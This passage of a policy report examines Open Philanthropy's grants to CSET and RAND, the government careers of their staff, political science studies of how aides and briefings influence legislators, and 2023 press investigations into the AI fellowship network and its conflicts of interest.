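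| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | From 2021: senior director for technology and national security, National Security Council | Anthropic |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | From 2021: director for technology and national security, National Security Council; later an adviser at the Commerce Department | Institute for Progress, a think tank |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | From 2021: technology posts at the White House, later special adviser on AI | Johns Hopkins University |

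These are the prominent cases, so they don't show what share of CSET staff enter government. CSET's 2021 announcement mentioned former staff at the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress, but gave no names or numbers. It also said that some current staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch, so CSET was also placing people in government while they were still on its staff.

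Most of the four were strong candidates for government before CSET hired them. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official. Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had published a book on cybersecurity and relations between states. Chhabra also had a connection to the Brookings Institution, where the moderator welcomed him "back" when he spoke as a White House official (Brookings' *Global China* (2022)). Michael Sulmeyer, a founding senior fellow, had directed plans for cyber policy at the Pentagon before CSET and later returned there as assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy.

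CSET may still have changed what these people knew and whom they knew. All four worked on technology in a small part of the White House, and colleagues who have shared an employer can easily exchange ideas. They may also have helped one another get hired. Their concentration in one area seems more significant than their number, which is tiny compared with the federal government.

It's less clear that they took Open Philanthropy's priorities with them. In his Brookings talk of September 2022, Chhabra explained why the administration no longer wanted to stay just a couple of generations ahead in critical technologies such as advanced chips, and now had to try to "extend absolute advantage". Three years earlier, Open Philanthropy had justified CSET's launch grant partly by the danger of caring too much about technological superiority. Chhabra was speaking for the administration, and someone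 can want a large lead and also worry about accidents, but his speech probably wasn't what people would have predicted from CSET's funding.

### Matheny's RAND

Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*. RAND is much larger than CSET, studies subjects from housing to nuclear weapons and works mostly for government clients. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND the first in a series of gifts for technology policy.

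Alstott became founding director of the new Technology and Security Policy Center. He had worked on technology competition at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, in the same White House as Matheny. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore, adds that he was also running a technology forecasting programme at the National Science Foundation. Some people in this field work for a think tank and the government at the same time.

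In September 2023 RAND's Alstott and CSET's Murdick testified about the dangers of advanced AI before a Senate subcommittee. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His remark is unusually direct evidence that a senator listened, though "underscored" suggests he was already frightened, so the testimony may not have changed his mind.

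Some of RAND's most important advice never appeared in its publications. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report" and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND later told Politico that he wanted it kept private because it wasn't final. RAND staff also gave the White House draft text for the 2023 executive order.

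### RAND's own fellows

Much of the new money paid for training. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship takes people from undergraduate to mid-career level. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a listing on an effective altruism jobs board, describes terms of about six months, which RAND can renew for up to three years. Fellows in the United States receive $40,000 to $200,000 and help with health insurance. They may work full-time or part-time and must be able to obtain a government security clearance.

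RAND's fellows work for the organisation that pays them, unlike Horizon's. They do independent studies in the centre's fields, mentored by RAND experts, and may spend up to one day a week on projects for RAND's paying clients. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, an earlier notice on the same board, gives the purpose as developing "new generations of policy analysts and implementors". The word "implementors" implies that RAND expects some fellows to later carry out policy in government.

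Advertising on that board may draw like-minded applicants, as Horizon's fellowship may, but RAND also recruits elsewhere. Its 2025 notice for an *AI Policy Research Resident* appeared on a site for people with security clearances, a rather different group.

The same notice lists where the centre's alumni have gone. In government, these places include the National Security Council, the Defense Department, Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls. The list also includes the American and British AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office, and the AI companies Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. RAND gives no names, dates or numbers, so there could be one former employee at each place or many. The list covers everyone who has left the centre, so it doesn't show where the fellows in particular went.

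Adding up the network's fellows also risks double counting. Horizon has placed fellows at RAND and counts RAND's graduate school among its alumni's destinations, so one person could appear in Horizon's placement figures, in its retention figures and among RAND's alumni. Matheny was also on Horizon's board in September 2024.

### What Open Philanthropy gave RAND

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
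| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund |
| May 2023 | $10 million or $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training; RAND's graduate school; a centre for China studies; research fund |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
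| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend every gift in the table except the last. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* explains that he chose to launch the training programme and the research fund with the first. He renewed both with the gifts described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The $6 million described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* went to the centre itself. The last gift went to a project called Canary, according to Longterm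 Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the funder's grant record.

Press and Senate accounts give different totals for Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND because they count different gifts. Politico added the $5.5 million from April to the $10 million for biosecurity, for a total of $15.5 million, and RAND's spokesman spoke of "more than $15 million". DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* also used the $15.5 million figure. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risk. The letter's footnote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) leaves out the biosecurity gift and cites those from April and October, $5.5 million and $10.5 million, which add up to $16 million.

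The two totals are close only by coincidence, because they have only the April gift in common. The three gifts of 2023 add up to $26 million if the biosecurity gift was $10 million, or $30 million if it was $14 million, the amount Good Ventures now lists. The funder may have increased that gift after Politico's article, or Politico may have had only part of the sum. Either way, both totals understate what RAND received that year, although Cruz's is right for the AI gifts alone.

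Open Philanthropy's later gifts to RAND attracted less attention. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the $5 million gift of 2024 among others. By September 2025, the AI gifts totaled $42 million, or $56 million including $14 million for biosecurity.

Tax filings roughly confirm the amounts. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* counts $39.3 million from Good Ventures to RAND in 2023 and 2024, while the table gives $39.5 million or $43.5 million, depending on the size of the biosecurity gift. The filings are closer to the lower figure, but that doesn't settle the size of the gift, because some of the money may have arrived later. The exact total in the filings is $39,333,334, which suggests that Good Ventures paid at least one gift in thirds.

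### A small part of RAND, a large part of its AI work

RAND took in roughly $350 million a year in the early 2020s. The $16 million in AI gifts was about 5 per cent of that, and all three 2023 gifts together were at most 9 per cent. Losing them would not have threatened RAND's survival, whereas CSET could hardly have existed without Open Philanthropy.

The comparison looks different without government contracts. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners* reported in 2020 that only $9.9 million of RAND's revenue came from philanthropic contributions. Open Philanthropy's AI gifts in 2023 alone were more than one and a half times that, but by then RAND was raising much more from donors. RAND (2024) announced that a fundraising campaign had raised over $466 million, with gifts for veterans, housing, health and education, and that it had set up a new division,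 Global and Emerging Risks, during the campaign. Open Philanthropy's 2023 and 2024 gifts equal about 9 per cent of the campaign total.

The gifts were probably crucial for the centre itself. Donors can pay for research that no government client has requested, and RAND acknowledges that donors support much of the centre's research and that its own staff initiate much of it. RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, a 2026 job notice, puts the centre's size at about 75 full-time staff after a merger with RAND's biosecurity centre. If each costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the total is about $19 million. Open Philanthropy's gifts averaged roughly $20 million a year in 2023 and 2024, when the two centres were smaller. Some of that money went to the graduate school and to China studies, but enough remained to pay for most of the centres' early growth.

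Open Philanthropy shares these priorities with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records $1 million from him in 2025.

### RAND's centre in 2026

The merger took effect on 1 October 2025 and created the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Its founding director is Sella Nevo, an information security expert who had led a Google team that used machine learning to forecast floods. RAND's *Staff* lists separate heads for AI policy, AI security, and biological risk. CAST also studies the power and computing that AI needs, and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror-image molecules and might endanger all other life.

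In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo called the centre "pivotal" to US policy and to security at AI companies. He cited its advice to the government and leading AI companies on building data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. He also said that tests by Canary, which RAND runs with the AI-testing organisation METR, show AI models getting closer to being able to synthesise pathogens on their own. These are the director's own claims about his centre. His account is evidence of what RAND told the government, but not of what the government did with the advice.

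In January 2026 Jim Mitre became RAND's chief research officer, responsible for all its US research (RAND (2026)). He had led Global and Emerging Risks, the division that contains CAST, so someone who knows the AI work well is now in charge of priorities across the organisation. Open Philanthropy's money probably does not explain his promotion, since Mitre is a defence policy specialist and RAND's main business is defence.

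### Did the money affect the advice?

RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. The grant records are good evidence of how much money RAND received, when, and for what broad purpose, and biographies are good evidence of where people worked, but neither is enough to test Hiday's claim. Evidence that a donor affected a recommendation would have to come from other sources, such as emails about a draft or a project that RAND dropped.

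The records suggest a simpler reason why Open Philanthropy and the think tanks so often agree. Open Philanthropy funds people whose judgement it already trusts, so it has little need to tell them what to conclude. It gave money to RAND because it admired Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. The money still determines how many such people RAND can hire and which questions they have time to study. On this account, Open Philanthropy made certain views more common and better researched in Washington without changing anyone's mind.

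The timing of Alstott's licensing plan fits this account. He emailed it on 19 April 2023, the same month as the first gift, after sharing it with dozens of congressional aides. A detailed plan takes time to write and circulate, so he had probably started before the money arrived. He may already have known it was coming, because donors and think tanks usually discuss a gift of this size for months. But he had worked on technology risks in the White House before he joined RAND, and he may well have wanted licensing whoever paid him.

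The centre's researchers don't appear to be under orders to frighten officials. A RAND newsletter from the time of the merger led with an article that considered six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that it probably wouldn't (RAND). Another report recommended faster permits and other changes that could add between 92 and 297 gigawatts of available power in the United States by 2030, which would help companies build AI faster. In more worrying work featured in the same newsletter, researchers from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 AI tools for biology, studied 57 closely and gave 13 the highest priority for measures against misuse. This is a small sample, and possibly a flattering one, because RAND chose what to feature.

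A better test would compare RAND's donor-funded projects with its government-commissioned projects on the same subject. If the donor-funded projects recommended licensing or reporting rules much more often, the source of the money would seem to matter, though the difference could also arise because RAND assigned different researchers to each group. RAND publishes a list of CAST's funders, but the comparison requires knowing who funded each study.

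Cruz's letter asked for some of the missing career records. It gave RAND two weeks to identify everyone who had advised the government on the 2023 executive order, everyone it had hired from the federal government since the order, and everyone at RAND whom another organisation had paid since January 2021. Full answers would allow a proper count in place of scattered biographies. They would also show whether the people who advised on the order were those paid by outside organisations, which the grants do not show.

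## What experiments and statistical studies show about staff and expert advice

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of an AI fellowship, so no one has directly measured how having a fellow changes what a congressional office does. Complete career records of the kind Cruz requested would not fill this gap, because they would show only who worked where. The closest evidence comes from political scientists' studies of lobbyists, state legislators and ordinary congressional aides. None of these studies is about AI, and some apply to fellows much better than others.

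### What free help does to an office's priorities

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. If they mainly bought votes or changed minds, they would spend most of it on undecided legislators. Legislators also give plenty of access to think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains both patterns by treating lobbying as a subsidy, in which the lobbyist gives research, political intelligence and labour to a legislator who wants the same thing but doesn't have the time to pursue it.

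In Hall and Deardorff's model, an office divides a limited amount of effort between one issue and everything else, according to the legislator's preferences. A lobbyist's help is a subsidy that lets her do more without changing what she wants, and some of the effort it frees goes to other issues. If a lobbyist drafts a speech that she was going to give anyway, her aide has a free afternoon and may spend it on farm policy. Less effort shifts to other issues when the office has to put in its own time to use the help, for example by assigning an aide to develop an amendment with the lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant and think it is more realistic.

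Their model is about lobbyists, but it extends easily to a fellow who costs the office nothing. Suppose a hypothetical office has four policy aides who each spend a tenth of their time on AI, or 0.4 of an aide in total. A fellow joins, and the member still wants a tenth of the office's effort to go to AI. If the fellow can work on anything, AI now gets 0.5 of a person, a gain of only 0.1. If she works only on AI, the office can move its own aides to other subjects. AI then gets one full person, a gain of 0.6, and the other 0.4 of her year in effect adds to the office's work on those other subjects.

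If a subcommittee's four aides spend 60 per cent of their time on AI, adding a fellow would raise its effort on AI from the equivalent of 2.4 people to 3, even if the fellow can work on anything. A funder who cared only about AI would therefore do best to support offices that already prioritise it.

This calculation assumes that the aides and the fellow are interchangeable, an assumption that fits Horizon's recruits least well. If none of the four aides understands machine learning, a fellow who does can do work that the office otherwise couldn't. But the office directs the fellow's work, so she may not spend the year on AI.

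On this theory, fellowships should produce more bills, hearings and amendments from members who were already interested in AI, but win over few others. Hall and Deardorff think trying to change a legislator's mind directly makes sense only when her preference is weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They expect these conditions to coincide fairly rarely.

The theory may fit AI poorly, because many members want to do something about AI without knowing what. A member who wants AI to be safe could end up supporting licensing, a reporting rule or more money for research. Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that their model leaves out disagreement about the means to a shared goal. An adviser who turns a member's vague concern into a licensing bill has influenced policy a lot without changing the member's goal.

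The theory also explains why anti-corruption rules do little to limit this kind of influence, since a legislator who accepts help with something she already believes in has betrayed nobody. But if only some groups can afford to provide such help, their causes get more of Congress's attention. Hall and Deardorff regard this as a problem for political equality, even when every legislator behaves properly.

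### Briefing legislators at random

Adam Zelizer ran an experiment on expert advice while working as the intern for a Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a state legislature he does not name. He describes it in his Columbia University dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), and in an article, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). Over about a month, he met 76 legislators one at a time and used nonpartisan research reports to brief them on veterans' bills he had picked at random. This random selection let him compare the same legislators' support for bills with and without a briefing.

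A briefing made legislators 60 per cent more likely to cosponsor a bill. The effect was largest among those whose ideology already inclined them to support the bill, and those unlikely to support it remained unconvinced. This fits the subsidy theory fairly well. The briefings criticised a drafting error in one of the bills, and briefed legislators were less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it. A reminder that the bill existed would not have had that effect, so they seem to have taken in what Zelizer told them.

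The 60 per cent increase is from a low base. In the last assembly before the experiment, the median member of the state's lower house cosponsored 4.7 per cent of veterans' bills. A 60 per cent increase would bring that to about 7.5 per cent, or about three more bills in every hundred. Cosponsoring is also an easy way to show support, and many bills with cosponsors never come to a vote.

Zelizer repeated the experiment the following year to see whether the effect spread between legislators who shared an office. Legislators whose officemate was briefed responded nearly 80 per cent as strongly as those who were briefed directly. This happened with bills that reached the floor but not with bills that failed in committee, which suggests that legislators ask a colleague mostly when they have to vote. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), he concludes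 that changing one legislator's mind can change others' minds too. Members of Congress don't share offices, so a fellow's advice may spread less easily there.

In another experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Discussion raised support for those bills, and cosponsorship rose most among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. These legislators were normally less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's general views were close to their own, but discussion nearly eliminated that reluctance. Conversation across party lines may therefore have an effect that briefing sympathetic members does not.

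These experiments are the best evidence that expert advice can change what legislators do, but the setting was unusually favourable. The legislature was part-time and had few staff. It had no standing committee on veterans' affairs, and none of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists there represented veterans. Zelizer was offering information to legislators who had recently lost their main source of it, a joint committee on veterans' affairs. Before that committee closed, the median lower-house member had cosponsored 12.5 per cent of veterans' bills.

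Congress has no such lack of information on AI, so a fellow's memo competes with briefings from Google, Meta and OpenAI. But a fellow spends a year in the office and can answer follow-up questions. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

### How much of an office's work depends on its staff

Members of Congress are unlikely to let researchers assign their aides at random, so studies of congressional staff rely on what happens when aides change jobs. If an aide moves from office A to office B, and B then writes more bills while A writes fewer, the aide was probably productive. Kao and Ji (2025) applied this idea in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, using House payroll records from 2016 to 2022. The records cover 732 representatives and roughly 15,000 personal staff, of whom about 2,800 moved between offices.

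Their basic model adds up the contributions of everyone in an office:

*bills = the sum of the aides' contributions + the office's own contribution + the effect of that quarter + chance*

The "office's own contribution" includes the representative and anything else that doesn't change, such as a permanent committee seat. A computer can estimate each term because the same aides appear in different teams over time. "Bills" here means bills the representative cosponsored from the day they were introduced.

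Kao and Ji attribute at least 40 per cent of the gap between high-output and low-output offices to staff, and 49 per cent in the simplest version of their model. The share falls to between 20 and 25 per cent for bills that get out of committee or pass the House, then rises to about 40 per cent for bills that become law. The dip makes sense because committee staff and party leaders take over in the middle stages. It also suggests that a fellow in a member's personal office will have more effect on whether a bill is introduced than on whether the House passes it.

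The 40 per cent figure is for all the staff in an office together, about 13 people on average. It also includes everything that follows an aide from job to job. Kao and Ji point out that lobbyists and others may keep supplying a particular aide with ideas, or even finished bills. An aide who stays in close touch with researchers at CSET or RAND could therefore look highly productive partly because of the researchers' work. The method cannot separate this outside influence from the aide's own contribution.

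A more basic problem is that the payroll data probably leave out fellows on outside salaries, because they draw no House pay. If a fellow drafted a bill, the model would attribute it to the member or to a colleague on the payroll.

Some other findings are encouraging for fellowships. Aides affect an office's output as soon as they arrive, and the effect lasts until they leave. The average aide stays for just over two years, so a one-year fellowship is nearly half the average stay. Productive aides also achieve more when they work for effective representatives, which is another reason for fellows to choose their office carefully.

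Kao and Ji also estimated how much staff affect the political content of bills. Representatives account for most of the left-right distance between the parties, while staff pull the more extreme offices in each party towards the middle. On less partisan issues, staff account for about 80 per cent of the differences between offices. AI may have been one of those issues for much of this period, which would give aides more room to affect AI bills. This is a guess, because the researchers identified less partisan issues through a statistical summary of voting patterns and did not study particular subjects.

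### Do aides carry their old office's habits with them?

To find out whether aides bring particular ideas to a new job, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied members who had employed the same senior or policy aides. They covered seven Congresses, from 1997 to early 2011, and tested whether these members resembled each other more than their party, seniority, committee posts and other characteristics would predict.

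The model is *y = ρWy + Xβ + ε*. Here *y* is each member's score, *W* records which members share staff, *X* contains the members' other characteristics, *β* is the effect of those characteristics, and *ε* is what the model leaves unexplained. The important number is *ρ*. If it is zero, knowing that two members share staff doesn't help predict how similar their scores are, once their other characteristics are taken into account. If it is 0.1, a one-point rise in the scores of the members linked to a representative predicts a 0.1-point rise in hers.

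For legislative effectiveness, a score based on how many bills a member sponsors and how far they get, *ρ* was 0.043 among members who shared senior aides such as chiefs of staff (95 per cent interval about 0.01 to 0.10). For voting records, it was 0.028 when the researchers included policy aides and indistinguishable from zero for senior aides alone. These effects are small. Party, the district's politics and a few other traits already explained at least 88 per cent of the variation in voting, which left little for staff to explain.

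Similar members might also hire similar people. Montgomery and Nyhan checked this by testing links that should have no effect. Sharing junior staff made no difference to effectiveness, which supports their interpretation. They also tested pairs of members who would share a senior aide only in the future. The estimate was 0.027, with uncertainty wide enough to include both zero and the original 0.043. Some of the resemblance may therefore have existed before the aide moved, and Montgomery and Nyhan think hiring and influence probably both contribute.

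Almost all of these moves were within one party. Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy aides worked for members of both parties. The results therefore provide little evidence about a fellow who works for a Republican one year and a Democrat the next, as a nonpartisan programme allows.

A sudden loss of staff can provide a cleaner test than a job move. When legislative service organisations, which pooled research on shared interests, were abolished in 1995, the members who led them lost staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a study that used this change to estimate the effect of losing staff. The cut did not depend on each leader's own hiring choices. But these leaders were presumably more active than most members, and losing experienced staff is not quite the reverse of gaining a newcomer.

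Staff experience seems to matter in its own right. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites research by McCrain that found a positive correlation between the combined experience of an office's staff and its legislative success. Kao and Ji cite a 2020 study by Crosson and colleagues in which experienced aides helped new members and committee chairs, but not the average member. Many AI fellows know a great deal about the technology but little about how to get an amendment through a committee. They may still be very useful, but these studies are not evidence of that.

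Contacts also have a value separate from knowledge. Kao and Ji cite work by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) to support the view that much of the value of former aides who become lobbyists comes from their connection to their old boss. Similarly, a fellow who later joins a think tank may get her memo read because people in her old office remember her, regardless of what the memo says.

### Whose views reach the staff

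Aides also tell members what voters want, and they are often wrong. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed senior congressional aides in 2016 and compared their estimates of constituents' opinions with what constituents actually thought. The survey included questions on raising the minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. The aides' errors ran in a consistent direction, so they did not cancel out.

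The aides' errors were correlated with whom they listened to, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues link the errors to reliance on business and conservative groups. If the people an aide hears from affect what she thinks the public wants, a network of safety-minded fellows and think tanks could similarly affect how urgent Congress believes the public finds AI risk. It could also counterbalance the technology companies. The survey is not strong evidence for either possibility, because aides may consult groups whose picture of the public they already share, and because public opinion is much more settled on the minimum wage than on how to regulate an AI model.

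Such errors may be hard to correct. In a field experiment for his dissertation, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018), Kalla found that most state legislators were not interested in learning about public opinion. The legislators in Zelizer's experiment did respond to research about what bills would do. The two experiments differed too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that legislators may listen more to a fellow who explains how a bill works than to one who explains what voters think of it.

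### Why nobody can easily test a fellowship

Comparing offices that have AI fellows with offices that don't would not isolate the fellows' effect, because the offices that request a fellow are different to begin with. The member may already care about AI, sit on a committee that deals with it, or have a large technology employer in the district. Suppose such offices would introduce an AI bill 20 per cent of the time without any help, and other offices 5 per cent of the time. Offices with fellows would then be four times as likely to introduce an AI bill even if the fellows had no effect.

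Comparing offices with and without fellows can also understate a fellow's effect, because an office may request a fellow when it is short of staff, and such an office might introduce few bills either way. Comparing the same office before and after the fellow arrives avoids some of these problems but can overstate the effect, because a member who plans to write an AI bill next year has a good reason to request a fellow this year.

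Fellows also choose their offices, so the most promising offices may get the most capable people. But since most Horizon fellows have more than one offer, some offices make offers to fellows who go elsewhere. These offices would be a much better comparison group than Congress as a whole. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the fellows had reasons for turning them down, and some of the offices may have found another fellow.

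Even with a perfect lottery, small numbers would be a problem. In a hypothetical fellowship, an office has a 5 per cent chance of introducing an AI bill in a given year, and a fellow doubles it to 10 per cent. That would be an impressive result for one person, but twenty offices with fellows would introduce only two bills a year on average, compared with one for twenty offices without them.

Chance could easily hide a difference of one bill. With these numbers, the offices without fellows would introduce at least as many bills as the offices with them in about 39 per cent of trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 435 offices in each group, or 870 in total, but Congress has only 535 voting members. A programme the size of TechCongress, with about 15 fellows a year, would also take 29 years to place fellows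 in 435 offices, and what counts as an AI bill would have changed considerably by then.

A null result from a small study would therefore mean very little, since it could occur whether a fellowship doubled the number of AI bills or achieved nothing.

Researchers could learn more by counting more frequent events, such as questions at hearings, amendments and cosponsorships. Zelizer's design is particularly efficient because he randomised bills as well as people, so each legislator provided several comparisons. A fellow could similarly choose at random which of thirty pending AI bills to brief her member on in detail. If the member then cosponsored those bills more often than the others, the briefings would be the likely reason.

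Such a study would measure the effect of a briefing rather than that of a fellow's full year in the office. If members passed the fellow's advice on to colleagues, as Zelizer's legislators apparently did, comparisons between offices would also understate her effect, because offices without a fellow would get some of the benefit. The host might also reasonably object to an adviser who withheld half of her advice at random.

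Counting bills would miss the rarer ways in which a fellow might matter. For example, one clause in a large spending act could have more effect than fifty bills that die in committee. Such cases have to be studied individually.

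## What the 2023 press investigations found about funding and conflicts of interest

Journalists have looked at individual AI fellows more closely than academics have. In the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon traced Open Philanthropy's money to more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the later criticism of the network repeats this article, which contains both facts Bordelon established and suspicions his sources voiced.

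Bordelon had good evidence that Horizon fellows were present in government. Horizon's website listed fellows and their hosts, and one Senate fellow's biography there named OpenAI as the previous employer. Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows at a September 2023 Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press and public. Besides the grants to CSET and RAND, Bordelon found grants to another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). One, in 2020, specifically funded the work of Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI.

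Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows after the first $3 million, because the figure depended on how many of them stayed for a second year. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

Bordelon's most unusual document was an April 2023 email in which RAND's Jeff Alstott privately circulated his licensing plan, which aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott said congressional aides already had the plan, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing. The email is good evidence that Alstott was lobbying for licensing, in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is weak evidence that he was the reason the senators proposed it. Politico does not identify the aides or report what they did with the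 plan, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had also urged Congress to license AI developers.

### What other journalists added

The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, the progressive online show TYT (2023) and Fortune's AI newsletter all quickly summarised the story and credited Politico. In the Fortune piece, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) went further than Bordelon by writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. She added the useful context that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, but reported nothing new about the fellows. She also repeated Politico's doubtful claim that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers Capitol Hill. Because all three reports rest on Politico's article, they add almost nothing to the evidence.

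A week after Politico's article, Semafor published *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), which described three new groups working on the dangers of advanced AI. Only one, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had a funding link to Open Philanthropy. It got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million for work on AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, a health entrepreneur, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Anonymous donors from technology and finance provided the first money for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had already met two dozen lawmakers.

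Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard. Daniel Colson, who ran the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had helped organise such groups at other colleges, though he was now distancing himself from the movement. The new groups were therefore linked more by effective altruism than by a shared funder, and cutting off Open Philanthropy's money would not have stopped all of them. Still, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funding source Matsakis identified, with more than $330 million for preventing harm from future AI.

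The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from late 2025, mixes new reporting with old. The newspaper counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had hosted Horizon fellows, so the placements don't look partisan. It also found two fellows, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose profiles on Horizon's website mention work on export controls. Both hosts routinely deal with export controls, so the fellows would probably have worked on the subject whoever paid them.

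The Examiner article's main criticism comes from Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight at POGO and who told Politico in 2023 that the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress. The Examiner doesn't date the quote, so a reader could easily take it as a comment on the export control work, which Stretton had not been discussing.

### How Open Philanthropy chose the first fellows

Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Bordelon contrasted this with the August 2022 invitation to candidates who shared the funder's interests, but Open Philanthropy's public recruitment notices for the first two rounds are stronger evidence against their claim.

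Open Philanthropy's first call for applications, in 2021, described the fellowship as a way to "grow the community" of people working where US policy met its own longtermist work, which is motivated by concern for the far future. According to the programme's own account on the Effective Altruism Forum, Technology Policy Fellowship, the application form asked candidates how their interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forum, someone asked how the programme differed from the TechCongress and AAAS fellowships. The organisers replied that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of technologies such as AI.

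The next year's call made "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" a criterion. Open Philanthropy (2022) listed it first among three things, besides seniority, that it would "largely be looking for". The other two were aptitude for policy work and some expertise in technology.

This second round matters most for Congress because the 2022 call included a congressional track, while the known hosts of the first 15 fellows were agencies and think tanks. The call recruited fellows to start in 2023, so those whom Bordelon found in Senate offices that October had probably applied under the alignment criterion.

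Levine said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing fellows while Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants. That may be literally true, but the consultants recruited under Open Philanthropy's name and to its priorities, and the programme officer was Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI policy grantmaking. Alignment with those priorities is a looser test than belief in a coming catastrophe. Someone who thought AI very important but doubted that it would kill anyone might have passed, and the August 2022 document described "ideological diversity" as valuable. Even so, "does not screen" is a poor description of how the programme chose its first two classes.

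The description may be fair for later cohorts. In its call for the 2026 cohort, the Horizon Institute for Public Service (2025) emphasised that the government has difficulty finding and keeping expertise. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

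Open Philanthropy had less control over where the fellows went. According to the programme's web page, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, finalists had to find their own hosts and left the programme if they failed. But a second term required Open Philanthropy's agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's. That gave the funder some leverage over people already working in government, though nobody has reported it refusing one.

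### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Stretton's main objection was that Open Philanthropy had links to companies that Congress was considering how to regulate. Bordelon listed several.

| Link in October 2023 | Company | Did the person or funder stand to profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in 2021 | Anthropic | Yes, but he pledged any returns to philanthropy |
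| Muehlhauser was one of four board members | Anthropic | No, according to Levine |
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | Probably, through his wife |
| RAND's Jason Matheny was one of five members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | No, according to RAND |
| Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017 | OpenAI | No, it was a grant |
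| Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016 | OpenAI | No, the money went to Asana |
| Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana | OpenAI | Politico does not report whether he did |

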